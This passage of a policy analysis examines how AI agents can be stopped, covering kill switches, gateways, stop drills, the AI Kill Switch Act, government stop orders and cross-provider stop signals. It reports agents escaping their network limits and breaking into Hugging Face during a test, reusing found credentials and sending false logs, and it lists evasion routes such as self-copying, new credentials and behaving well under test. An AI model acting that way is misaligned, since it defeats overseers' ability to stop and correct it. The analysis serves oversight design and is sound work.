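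凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the system works. The monitoring software sends Control Room the number of the job to stop. When the job next requests model output, OpenAI's servers check whether it still has permission to run, and refuse if it doesn't. The 35-second delay arises because the servers store recent permissions for a short time instead of checking each one afresh. OpenAI hopes to eliminate it.

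Control Room is also designed to fail closed, so if it breaks down or someone tampers with it, the servers refuse every request that depends on it. But OpenAI uses it only for research, where the company runs both the model and the agent. OpenAI told reporters that its public services have separate emergency arrangements, so the 35 seconds do not show how quickly it could stop a customer's agent.

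A gateway that checks every call against the current policy could stop an agent even faster, because only calls already in progress would go through. But if the gateway stored its decisions for 35 seconds, it would have the same delay as Control Room.

The table adds the time before the order, assuming five minutes for detection and 30 minutes for the decision. The agent takes 1,050 actions in that time.

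| Method | Longest delay after the decision | Actions after the decision | Total actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disable the identity | 60 minutes | 1,800 | 2,850 |
| Revoke the token early | 15 minutes | 450 | 1,500 |
| Halt the model's output, as in Control Room | 35 seconds | About 17 | About 1,067 |
| Refuse every call at a gateway | Almost none | Those in flight | Slightly over 1,050 |

Replacing an hour-long token with a check on every call removes most of the delay after the decision to stop an agent. Once the stop takes less than a minute, a faster switch makes almost no difference to the total time, and the half hour spent deciding becomes the largest part. A deadline only for the switch would not shorten the decision, so the law should also set a deadline for responding to serious alarms. It should measure a stop from the order to the agent's last action, because the agent may keep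 acting for an hour after an administrator clicks the switch.

### Measures short of a shutdown

People take time to decide partly because a mistaken shutdown is very disruptive. Milder measures cause less disruption, so a provider can apply them sooner and even automatically.

The mildest option is to slow the agent down. If the gateway limited the refund agent to one action a minute as soon as the alarm sounded, the agent would take 30 actions during the half-hour decision instead of 900. A false alarm would cause only a short delay. Slowing an agent down helps much less if it can do its damage in one action, such as a large transfer.

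The next step is to remove one tool. The refund agent could lose its refund tool but still answer customers' questions. A gateway is a good place to enforce this because the model cannot change the gateway's rules.

Read-only access goes further by letting the agent look up orders but not change anything. It requires the gateway to have a reliable list of which tools make changes. Read-only access also helps only if reading is harmless, and it was not in the Medicare case, where the agent retrieved non-public data.

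Suspending an agent stops all its activity but preserves its memory and settings for investigators. Shutting it down ends the program and can destroy evidence unless the runtime saves the memory first. The law should therefore make suspension the usual choice when either would stop the harm.

Identity services are poorly suited to the milder steps. Microsoft notes that its access policies for agents can only allow or block a token. A law that required graduated measures would have to assign most of them to gateway operators, model providers or whoever controls the runtime.

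Salesforce's MuleSoft says in *How to see every AI agent in your enterprise* that the Agent Kill Switch it sells can halt a single request, a session, one agent or a customer's entire account. The operator can choose a soft stop, which lets work in progress finish, or a hard stop, which cuts off traffic immediately. The product blocks an agent's credentials as well as its traffic, and records each intervention in a hash-chained log.

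MuleSoft also told Axios, "The kill order holds, even if the agent tries to evade it." This claim has some basis, because MuleSoft's gateway can fetch outside credentials when a call needs them and never give them to the agent. But MuleSoft offers no test results, and blocking an agent at the gateway won't stop it if it has found other credentials, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did.

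Narrow stops, such as stopping one agent or removing one tool, also give a company much less reason to hide its other agents. Microsoft warns that blocking agent identities may push teams to build agents on generic application accounts. A company that loses all its agents because one misbehaved has a strong reason to keep the next ones off the register. If frequent broad stops had this effect, each would make the next harder to carry out.

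### Half-finished work and restarting

A stop may interrupt an agent halfway through a task. Suppose the refund agent has paid a customer but has not yet marked the order as refunded. If it restarts, it could pay the customer again. The payments company can prevent this by requiring a unique number with each refund and refusing to process the same number twice.

A soft stop avoids many of these problems but lets the harmful work finish along with the rest. It makes sense for an agent that is wasting money in a loop, but not for one that is sending refunds to a fraudster. After a block, OpenAI advises having a person compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do and review any changes it made. The application should not retry the blocked task automatically.

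Other services may depend on the agent. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) warns that a shutdown could disrupt daily work around the world and that organisations need a plan for it. Microsoft warns that if agent identities are disabled, existing agents may fail, products that expect such identities may stop working without an obvious error, and help desks may get more calls. It recommends that administrators first run a blocking policy in a mode that only reports what it would block.

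A trial run is sensible for planned changes but takes too long in an emergency. A hospital that uses an agent to order medicines should decide in advance which staff would place the orders if the agent stopped, and have them practise placing orders without it. Providers could ask deployers to mark such agents in the registry, so that an official choosing between a narrow and a broad stop would know what else might fail.

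Restarting a stopped agent can also be risky. MuleSoft advertises a Restore command that returns an agent to its exact previous state. This is useful after a false alarm, but if a malicious email is still in the agent's memory, the restored agent may resume the fraud. Someone should remove the cause, then restart the agent with reduced permissions.

Restoring access can also be slower than removing it. When an administrator disables a user's account and immediately enables it again, Microsoft's email service typically takes 35–40 minutes to recognise the change. After the system removes a deleted blueprint's agents, an administrator has 30 days to restore them and must restore each separately.

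The law should also limit who can restart an agent. In Microsoft's system, an owner of a deactivated application can reactivate it unless an administrator has first removed the owners. When a public authority has ordered an agent stopped, the provider should be able to prevent the deployer from restarting it on its own.

### Limiting damage before anyone notices

Some security writers think the focus on switches is a mistake. In the opinion article *Why kill switches won’t contain AI incidents*, Jane Smith (2026) argues for containment, which means restricting in advance what an agent can reach and do. The incidents of 2026 considerably support this view. OpenAI took 54 days to record the Medicare breach, and a switch that worked in 35 seconds would have been useless during that time because nobody knew there was anything to stop.

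Better monitoring shortens this delay, but it is unreliable. Axios reports on a test from Anthropic's risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, a model the company has since replaced. Anthropic put 40 simulated attacks through its monitoring ten times each. The monitoring missed half of the attacks every time and caught only eight every time. The attacks were designed for the test, so the results do not show how often the monitoring would miss ordinary misbehaviour. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before its agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that judgement already knowing the details of the incident.

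A spending limit can contain an agent even if nobody has detected a problem. At $450 every two seconds, the refund agent could pay out $810,000 in an hour. A limit of $5,000 a day would stop it after 11 refunds. A gateway could enforce this limit if its policy engine kept a running total, which the sample rule in Amazon's documentation does not do.

Containment can also fail, as it did when OpenAI's agents took over the service that was supposed to limit their internet access, and a deployer can't foresee every harmful action and set a limit for it. A switch is still necessary for these cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* accordingly describes several layers of defence, starting with isolated environments for research. A provider therefore shouldn't be able to satisfy a legal duty to contain agents by showing that it has a fast switch.

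### Testing whether the stop works

A provider's statement that it can stop an agent is weak evidence, so a regulator should require drills. Each drill would measure the time from an order to stop a particular agent until the agent's last action took effect. The provider would pass if that time was within a fixed limit, such as 60 seconds. Testers should confirm the result at the service receiving the agent's calls, because the gateway's log would not show calls made by another route.

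A reasonable minimum is 59 successes in 59 random trials. If the true success rate were only 95%, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.048, or 4.8%.

A provider with a 95% success rate would have a less than 5% chance of succeeding in all 59 trials, so a perfect result supports a success rate of at least 95%, with 95% confidence. With 58 trials the chance would be 5.1%, which is slightly too high. If the provider failed once, it would need 93 trials in total, with no other failure, to support the same claim. Regulators shouldn't allow a provider to repeat sets of 59 until one is perfect, because even a provider with a 95% success rate would eventually manage it.

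A success rate of 95% is still fairly low for an emergency system, since one stop in 20 could fail. To show with the same confidence that the rate is at least 99%, a provider would need 299 successes in 299 trials. Automated tests on harmless agents could make this practical.

The calculation holds only if the trials are independent and the tested agents resemble those the rule covers. Stopping the same refund agent 59 times in one afternoon is weak evidence that an agent with delegated access, or one that has created sub-agents, can be stopped. The testers should choose agents at random from the provider's registry, test them at random times and give the staff no warning. Some drills should happen at night, when the decision to stop an agent may take longer, and some while the stopping service is down, to check that it fails closed.

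An ordinary refund agent doesn't try to avoid being stopped, so even a perfect record of 59 successful drills shows only that the mechanism works on agents that don't resist. An agent that was trying to continue might copy itself to another machine, create new credentials, schedule work for later, or behave normally whenever it detected a test. Axios reports that researchers do not yet know whether people could stop a system designed to evade them.

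Regulators should therefore add drills in which expert attackers, or agents instructed to resist, try to keep working after the order. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system in this way and found several unknown weaknesses, some of which are now fixed. The 59-trial calculation doesn't apply to such tests, because an attacker who finds one method that works will use it every time. A provider should report each successful evasion method and how long it took to fix, and should not average these results with those of the routine drills.

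## Deciding who may order a stop

A provider that passes its drills still needs to know whose stop orders to follow. A stop order is an instruction from a public authority to slow, suspend or shut down an agent or model. The US government issued one to Anthropic in June 2026, and the order cut off many people the government had not meant to target.

### The order of 12 June

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter citing national security and ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then its most capable models, for all foreign nationals (Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The letter is not public, so this description comes from Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone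 within hours. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

The two sides disagree about the facts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a way around Fable's safeguards, known as a jailbreak, that could help someone get a cyberweapon working. The partner was reportedly Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls only when the company refused.

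Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only a handful of minor vulnerabilities. It said that the government had known about these before Fable's release and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had them too.

The Pentagon had already blacklisted Anthropic, which was fighting the decision in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. These facts don't prove a political motive, but the government had published no standard outsiders could use to judge whether the order was justified.

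It also did not publish its legal basis. Rozenshtein thinks it most likely relied on the Export Administration Regulations, which cover technology as well as physical goods. Under these rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country. The Commerce Department can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, without the public consultation normally needed for a new rule. It had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time it had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

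Whether the regulations go that far depends on what the government thinks Anthropic was exporting. They best fit the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on them would mainly have affected foreign employees. The government could also treat dangerous outputs, such as instructions for a cyberattack, as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those outputs, but it would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not catch them. The broadest theory is that using the model remotely is itself an export. Export controls have not traditionally covered foreign access to online software, which is why the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend them to it.

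### What a better identity check would have changed

If Anthropic had known every user's nationality, it could have kept the models running for Americans. Foreign customers, including those in allied countries, would still have lost access, and so would some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the flaw. Restricting access to Americans would not have made the models safer, because an American can use the same jailbreak.

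Even an accurate nationality check might not have satisfied an order that prohibited all foreign access. If the check correctly identified 99% of foreign nationals, 10,000 out of a million foreign users would get through, and each would put Anthropic in breach. A cautious company might still have disabled the models for everyone.

Agents make nationality harder to establish, because even a credential that names the user doesn't give their citizenship. If Maya's purchasing agent ran on Fable, Anthropic's customer would be Maya's firm, which might be the only company in the chain that knew her nationality. A credential could include verified citizenship without a name. But then everyone who used an agent would have to prove their citizenship to somebody, which seems a heavy burden for a control that doesn't separate dangerous users from harmless ones.

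An order aimed at conduct would not have needed a nationality check. The government could have told Anthropic to block requests that matched the jailbreak and suspend accounts that kept trying it. Whether this would have been enough depends on how well Anthropic's filters worked, which was the point in dispute.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

On 23 July 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to create a dedicated power to order a stop. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, 2026) says that the Commerce Department had to "awkwardly use an export law" against Anthropic. Under the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), the Secretary of Homeland Security would give the orders, acting through the director of CISA.

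The bill applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company that offers such a system to others would have to be able to do four things:

1. Stop the model from producing output.
2. End users' access to it.
3. Suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that poses a risk.
4. Shut the system down.

The government could have used the third ability in June. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its capabilities or moving the services that depend on it to an earlier version.

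The Secretary could issue an emergency order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- interference with a lawful instruction to shut a system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
- a system's concealment of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended

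The damage threshold is high, but the last category has no threshold. If a malicious email hijacked a refund agent built on a large model, the agent would be pursuing a goal that nobody responsible for it had intended. Read literally, the category would make a $4,500 fraud a covered incident. The company would have to report it within 15 days of learning of it, and the Secretary could issue an order, though it would have to be proportionate. Legislators could fix this by adding a minimum level of harm or by requiring that the system had resisted correction.

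The definition may also be too narrow to cover the cases that prompted the bill. It excludes events during "red-teaming or other structured testing", and OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke into Hugging Face. The government could argue that the agents had left the test by then, but a law written in response to this incident should not leave the question to a court.

Under the bill, the Secretary would probably have lacked the power to issue the June order. A partner had found a jailbreak, but neither side's account describes a covered incident that had already occurred. This limit might be sensible, but the bill doesn't repeal or restrict the export rules, so the Commerce Department could send the same letter again.

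### Which companies the bill would cover

To be covered by the bill, a company would have to run a model or a system that incorporates one, offer that technology to others through an online service, and earn at least $500 million a year from it, counting the revenue of companies under common control. It wouldn't need to have developed the model, although the sponsors describe the bill as a duty on developers. The table applies these conditions to several kinds of company.

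| Company | Runs or incorporates a covered model | Makes it available to others | Earns $500 million from it | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model provider | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cloud company that resells a frontier model from its own servers | Yes | Yes | If sales are large enough | Probably, for the largest |
| Software firm that sells agents built on another firm's model | Yes | Arguably | Rarely | A few, perhaps |
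| Gateway operator that runs no model | No | No | No | No |
| Bank whose agents serve only its staff | Yes | No | No | No |

A reseller's revenue depends on whether it records the full price customers pay or only its commission. If it charges customers $600 million for access to a model and passes $500 million to the developer, its revenue is $600 million under the first method and $100 million under the second. The bill refers to gross revenue, which suggests the larger figure, but accounting rules sometimes let a reseller record only its commission.

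The bill requires a company to be able to stop a covered technology "of such covered entity", but a cloud company that resells a model could argue that the model belongs to its developer. An order sent only to the developer might then leave copies running on the cloud company's servers. A clearer bill would place the duty on whoever controls the servers running the model.

The bill would not cover a gateway operator that only forwards and checks tool calls. It would cover Google as a model provider, but would require Google to stop the model, not to take the narrowest step of refusing a particular agent's calls at Agent Gateway. The Secretary would have to revise the definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year afterwards, so the bill could later extend to gateways without a new statute. But Congress should make a change that large, since it would bring in companies that have nothing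 to do with building models.

### How an emergency order would work

The Secretary would first consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The company would then have to carry out the order, preserve the model's weights and records, notify affected users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The government would verify this through an audit, an inspection or the system's own data. This settles in advance how officials will check that an order worked, as Feldgoise and colleagues think they should.

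The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force meanwhile. The Secretary would have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. A company could therefore wait a week for an answer from the same official who gave the order. It would also have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court in Washington to review the order, which would have no expiry date. The court would have no deadline for ruling.

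Only the company that received the order could use either procedure. A hospital that lost the use of its agents would depend on whether the model provider chose to challenge the order.

The maximum penalty would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. For a company just above the revenue threshold, 25 days of the higher penalty would equal a year's revenue from the technology. The largest providers could more easily pay the penalty and stay online. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which might matter more to them than the penalty.

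Some power to order a stop is justified because companies have weak reasons to stop their own products. A company that shuts down its model loses customers to competitors that keep theirs running. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall quotes Michael Vermeer of the research organisation RAND, who thinks that a local switch is technically trivial but that "the incentives are just not aligned" for anyone to use it.

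Hall reported on 15 September that the bill was still in committee. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again. Other proposals include a Senate bill and one from Representative Thomas Kean.

### Stop powers in other jurisdictions

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the seller of a high-risk system to design it so that staff at the organisation using it can interrupt it, through a "stop" button or a similar procedure, and bring it to a safe halt. The article doesn't let officials order anyone to do so. Under separate articles, national authorities can make firms withdraw a system that breaks the rules, and the European Commission can do the same for general-purpose models. National authorities can allow up to 15 working days for a withdrawal, a timescale that suits a defective product better than an agent that acts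 every two seconds.

Article 14 has the same delayed start and narrow coverage as the Act's logging duties, and it places no duty on a platform provider as such. A seller could still use a gateway to provide the stop button.

In the United Kingdom, a 2026 proposal would have created a power to shut down data centres in an AI emergency. *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026) reports that the government rejected calls for a kill switch. The title refers to the objection that a British switch would not stop systems built in the United States. This is a good argument against relying on British data centres alone, since a British company's agent may run on a model in Virginia. It is a weaker argument against stop orders in general, because a British bank could still refuse the agent's requests and the company deploying the agent could still withdraw its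 credentials.

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to be able to shut down their models. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that Newsom revived the idea on 18 September 2026 after the year's incidents, and Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026) introduced the experts who would work on it. One of the recommendations that followed in November would let state officials order an immediate shutdown of AI systems they consider dangerous, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026). These are still recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. If both California and Congress adopted such powers, a provider could receive one order to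 shut a model down and another to keep it running for a federal agency, so the federal law should specify which order takes priority.

China's 2023 rules on generative AI services require a provider that finds a user breaking the law to warn the user, restrict functions, or suspend or end the service, and to report the case. The rules cover companies that offer models to other software, including some of the firms behind agents, but apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. Singapore's 2026 framework for agents is voluntary. Australia's planned AI safety regulator would be an obvious body to give the power to order a stop, especially after the Medicare breach.

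### Political misuse and vague triggers

Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that it is still dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified. They also cite a poll in which six in ten American adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI would someday destroy humanity. That much public alarm gives officials a reason to order a dramatic shutdown, whatever the evidence. Officials could also use the power against a company the government dislikes, as some people suspected in June.

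The usual answer is to define in advance what can trigger a stop order. California's recommendation would not do this if it left officials to decide what counted as "dangerous". A better trigger would be one that an outsider could check, such as an agent entering another organisation's systems without authorisation or continuing to act after its deployer had tried to stop it. The official ordering the stop would have to state in writing which trigger applied and the evidence for it. A judge could privately review any evidence too sensitive to publish.

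Anthropic is less opposed to government power than the dispute suggests. Days before the letter arrived, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessment found unacceptable risks. He also asked for "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". An independent technical assessment would have been valuable in June, when the dispute was about how serious one jailbreak was. But an assessment might take days, so in an emergency it should come after the order.

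### Mistakes, deadlines and compensation

An honest official can also be wrong, because officials must decide whether to stop a model before they have all the facts. They will be blamed more for failing to stop a disaster than for stopping a harmless service. Payment firms refuse lawful customers for a similar reason.

A time limit would reduce the harm from a mistaken order. Emergency orders could lapse after seven days unless a judge extended them, and the government would have to prove its case at the hearing. Under this rule, the Commerce Department would have had to defend its June order by the 19th instead of leaving it in place until the 30th. The limit could be shorter for broad orders, since a week without a major model could harm millions of people, while suspending one agent for a week harms one deployer.

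Deployers should be able to challenge an order too, because their interests may differ from the provider's. A provider that hopes for government contracts may choose not to challenge a bad order. The court could let one deployer represent the rest, to avoid thousands of separate cases.

The bill offers no compensation. If the government had to pay for losses caused by an unjustified order, officials would have a reason to keep orders narrow, but they might also hesitate during a real attack for fear of a large payout. Payment could therefore depend on whether the order was reasonable given what officials knew when they issued it, and could cover only direct losses, such as the cost of hiring temporary staff. A deployer whose own agent caused the incident should receive nothing.

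### Foreign customers

Companies and governments outside the United States also worry that the US government might cut them off for reasons unrelated to anything their agents did. *The Kill Switch and the Long Arm* (Chavez, 2026) discusses three examples.

In the first case, the United States imposed sanctions on Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, over the court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Khan then reportedly lost access to his Microsoft-hosted email account. Microsoft told the British parliament that the court had made the decision to cut him off, but later corrected this testimony. According to press reports, Microsoft had warned the court to disconnect Khan or lose service entirely.

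In February 2026 the US Treasury proposed to bar American banks from holding accounts for MBaer, a Swiss bank. The next day MBaer dropped its appeal against a Swiss order revoking its licence and went into liquidation. The Treasury never finalised the measure. A proposal to cut off a service can evidently be enough to close a business that cannot operate without it.

The June order to Anthropic was the broadest of the three. It named no country or institution as its target and affected users in allied countries as much as anyone else.

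Cloud companies have responded by offering services run by European staff and promising to contest suspension orders in court. Chavez thinks these measures can slow a cut-off and make it harder to hide, but not prevent it, because a US sanctions order overrides any contract. The government would therefore have to limit itself, and Chavez proposes that Washington cut off a trusted partner only for listed reasons, such as evading sanctions or stealing model weights. It would normally give notice and a chance to fix the problem, and it would name its legal authority so that nobody could pass the order off as the provider's own decision. An order against a whole model would have to take the narrowest form that met the concern.

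These are good rules, and the requirement to identify the authority would have prevented much of the confusion over Khan's email. But a president could withdraw them. Chavez points out that the power to cut off customers is in permanent statutes, while the existing promises of restraint are mostly executive policies that the next administration can reverse. Allies would have good reason to trust the limits only if Congress wrote them into law. Even then, Chavez would apply them only to trusted partners, so customers in other countries would remain unprotected.

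### Critical services and the electricity supply

A stop order can endanger the people it is meant to protect if a hospital, an airport or a power company depends on the model. A 2026 opinion article in the Washington Examiner makes a strong version of this claim in its title, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it*. The claim is more plausible for some designs than for others. Hall describes a suggestion by Mark Nitzberg, an AI researcher at Berkeley, that every data-centre chip could require a message from the authorities each minute to keep running. An escaped agent would struggle to evade this, but an attacker who blocked the messages, or a fault at the agency sending them, could shut down every service on those chips. A switch that stops a system only on an authenticated order is safer for ordinary use.

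Chavez would keep AI systems that support essential public services running even during a full cut-off of a partner. An absolute exemption would go too far, because it would protect even an agent that was attacking the hospital it worked for. A more practical rule would require officials to check for critical users before issuing a broad order. If the delay would not make the harm worse, officials would also have to let those users switch to an older model or manual procedures first. The AI Kill Switch Act requires the Secretary only to consider such measures when writing the rules.

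Cutting the electricity is the least selective measure. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Brown University, concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully do this quickly to stop an escaped AI system.

In one example, a medium-sized company builds an agent on a licensed model and runs it in rented data-centre space. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals and utilities, and extracts payments disguised as consulting fees. The company notices nothing because the agent sends it false logs. The model's developer cannot stop it because the licence gives the developer no control over the running system. Revoking credentials doesn't work either, because the agent has created new ones that nobody has listed.

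Officials would first have to find the building where the agent is running. Running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so there are many more possible sites, and they are smaller and easier to miss. If officials then ordered the local utility to disconnect the site, its own generators and batteries could keep it running, as happened in two recent cases when data centres lost their grid connection. Even cutting off all power to the site would not stop an agent that had already copied itself elsewhere, as Colgan and colleagues acknowledge.

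They argue that if the companies involved will not act voluntarily, the realistic route is a court order, with the grid as a weak fallback. They also criticise current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to carry out that decision. The AI Kill Switch Act is open to this criticism. Its emergency orders go to large companies that offer AI models to others, so the Secretary could not use them against the medium-sized deployer in the example or a data centre that only rented space to that deployer.

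A law on AI agents should let officials send a narrow order to whichever company controls the relevant part of the system, such as a data centre operator, gateway operator or identity provider. If the company refuses the order or has doubts about it, a judge should be available to rule within hours, even at night, as judges already are for urgent search warrants.

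## Setting standards so that one rule fits every provider

An order to stop an agent may have to take effect at several companies. Suppose the refund agent runs on one firm's cloud and hands part of its work to an agent on another's. The second firm can act on a warning from the first only if its software can read the message and tell which agent it concerns. Likewise, it can use the first firm's agent identities and log entries only if its software can read them. Companies make this possible by agreeing on standards, which are published formats and procedures that anyone's software can follow.

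Without a common format, 20 providers would need 190 translations, one for each pair (20 × 19 ÷ 2), whereas with a common format each provider would need only one. A company whose agents stay within one cloud can manage with that cloud's private formats. *Toward a Safe Internet of Agents* (Wibowo and Polyzos, 2025) distinguishes such closed systems from open ones, where agents from different developers work together, and counts standard protocols among the four things an open system needs to be safe.

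The table lists the main standards and how far each has got.

| Purpose | Standard | Who maintains it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling tools | MCP | Agentic AI Foundation | Fifth version final in July 2026 |
| Passing tasks between agents | Agent2Agent (A2A) | Linux Foundation | In use |
| Identifying software | SPIFFE | Cloud Native Computing Foundation | Mature |
| Delegating authority | OAuth token exchange | Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Final since 2020, with extensions for agents in draft |
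| Signing web requests | HTTP Message Signatures | IETF | Final since 2024, with work on rules for bots since 2025 |
| Announcing revocation | Shared Signals Framework | OpenID Foundation | Final since September 2025 |
| Recording traces | OpenTelemetry | Cloud Native Computing Foundation | Core stable, AI conventions still in development in 2025 |
| Logging by AI systems | ISO/IEC 24970 and a related European draft | International and European standards bodies | Neither final in June 2026 |

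### Tool calls and messages between agents

MCP is the closest thing to a universal format for tool calls. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits, four times the number at the start of the year. Automated systems account for many downloads of this kind, so the figure is better evidence of growth than of the number of users.

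The July version is the largest revision since MCP's launch, according to the project's own blog, Model Context Protocol (2026). One change should help gateways, which previously had to open each message to find out what it asked for. The sender must now also put the request type and tool name in headers, short labels outside the message body, as mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* explains. A simple gateway could therefore block the refund tool by name. It would still have to open the message to find the amount, and it would need some assurance that the header matched the contents.

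The A2A protocol, which Google introduced in 2025, lets one agent give another a task and follow its progress. The first agent can ask to cancel the task, but the second may reply that it can't. Google Cloud's gateway carries A2A traffic but can't read its details, so a rule about what one agent may ask of another would be hard to enforce there, even when both agents use this published standard.

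Anthropic created MCP and gave it to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, set up that foundation in December 2025, with Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block as founding contributors (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). According to MCPowered, an independent guide to MCP, A2A had joined the Linux Foundation six months earlier as a separate project, and MCP's maintainers still steer MCP's technical development. Publishing a protocol doesn't give these bodies the power to fine or expel firms that misuse it, as a card network can, so any penalty would have to come from the law.

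### Identity and delegation

OAuth is the system behind most access tokens on the web, and MCP relies on it. Its token exchange standard lets a service swap one token for another that names both the user and the agent. Each exchange can add a name, so the last token in a chain could list Maya, her purchasing agent and the broker's agent if every firm's identity provider cooperated.

Under the standard, recipients are to treat the earlier agents on the list as information only and ignore them when deciding whether to allow a request. A law that required services to refuse any request with a stopped agent in its history would contradict the standard as written. Legislators could still impose the duty, but they would need to tell the IETF early enough for it to change the text.

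SPIFFE works across companies if they exchange the keys that verify each other's names. Since 2024, an IETF working group has been developing ways to carry such identities through a series of services. Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, proposes tying each agent's short-lived identity to a signature of its current code and model, and checking both whenever the agent performs a critical operation. If the model provider supplied the model's signature, this would expose an agent that someone had altered after approval.

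On the public web, an agent often visits sites that have no agreement with its provider. The agent's operator can sign each request to these sites, much as in Visa's scheme for shopping agents. But the signatures help enforcement only if sites restrict unsigned requests.

### Formats for logs

OpenTelemetry is an open format for recording what software does and how long each step takes. Its conventions for AI define common names for details such as the agent, the tool and the tool call's ID number. If two firms use these names, an investigator can search both firms' logs with the same query. Recording a tool call's parameters is optional because they may contain sensitive data, so a firm could follow the conventions fully and still omit the recipient of a refund from its logs.

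The July version of MCP also supports Trace Context, a web standard for passing a trace number from one system to the next. This supplies much of the shared identifier that an investigator needs to match logs from several firms. But Trace Context lets a firm start a new number when a request arrives from outside, which some firms do for privacy. A logging rule should require a firm that does this to record the link between the old and new numbers.

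OpenTelemetry mainly makes log entries readable elsewhere, so a provider would probably also need the ISO and European standards to decide what to log.

### A stop signal from provider A to provider B

The Shared Signals Framework is the best existing basis for stopping agents across companies. It lets one firm notify another when a session or credential is no longer valid. Suppose a malicious email hijacks the refund agent, which runs on provider A's platform. The agent sends a list of 500 refunds of $450 each to a payments agent on provider B's platform, which pays one every two seconds. When A stops the refund agent at 14:05, B's agent has paid 100 refunds and will pay the other 400, worth $180,000, in a little over 13 minutes. The token it uses may be valid for an hour, so waiting for it to expire would not stop these payments.

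A therefore sends B a message with these contents:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Sender | Provider A |
| Recipient | Provider B |
| Message number | A number that A never reuses |
| Subject | The refund agent's identity and the number of the task it gave to B |
| Event | Session revoked |
| Time | 14:05:00 |
| Reason | Suspected fraud |

A signs the message. B verifies the signature, checks that the message is addressed to B, and checks that it hasn't already processed the same message number. If an outsider forged or copied a message, the message would fail one of these checks.

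B then confirms receipt, and the standard procedure ends there. Under the framework, the message states a fact, that A has ended a session, and leaves B to decide what to do about it. Most of what a regulator cares about comes afterwards:

| Step | Do existing standards cover it? |
|---|---|
| A and B open a channel and exchange keys | Yes |
| A identifies the agent and its task | Partly, since the 2025 version has fields for a user, session or application but none for an agent |
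| A signs and sends the message | Yes |
| B verifies it and confirms receipt | Yes |
| B stops the remaining refunds | No |
| B reports when the last refund went out | No |
| A reports B if nothing happens | No |

The law would have to supply the last three steps. It could require B to suspend the task within 60 seconds of receiving a valid message and to report the time of the last refund. B's agent would then make at most 30 more payments, totaling $13,500. If B couldn't identify the task, it would have to say so within the same 60 seconds so that A could send more information.

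If B ignored the message, A would send it again, stop giving B new tasks and notify the regulator. The regulator could then order B directly to stop the task. B would also owe compensation for every refund it paid after the deadline, so it would have a reason to act before the regulator stepped in. These rules would not bind a provider in a country without such a law. The most A could do is refuse to give tasks to providers that don't accept stop signals, as American carriers refuse calls from firms outside the robocall database.

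B also needs protection from A, which may be a competitor or may have been hacked. A's message should therefore require B to stop only work that relies on authority that A's platform passed on. To have B suspend one of B's own customers, A would need an order signed by a public authority, and the framework has no standard way to attach one to the message.

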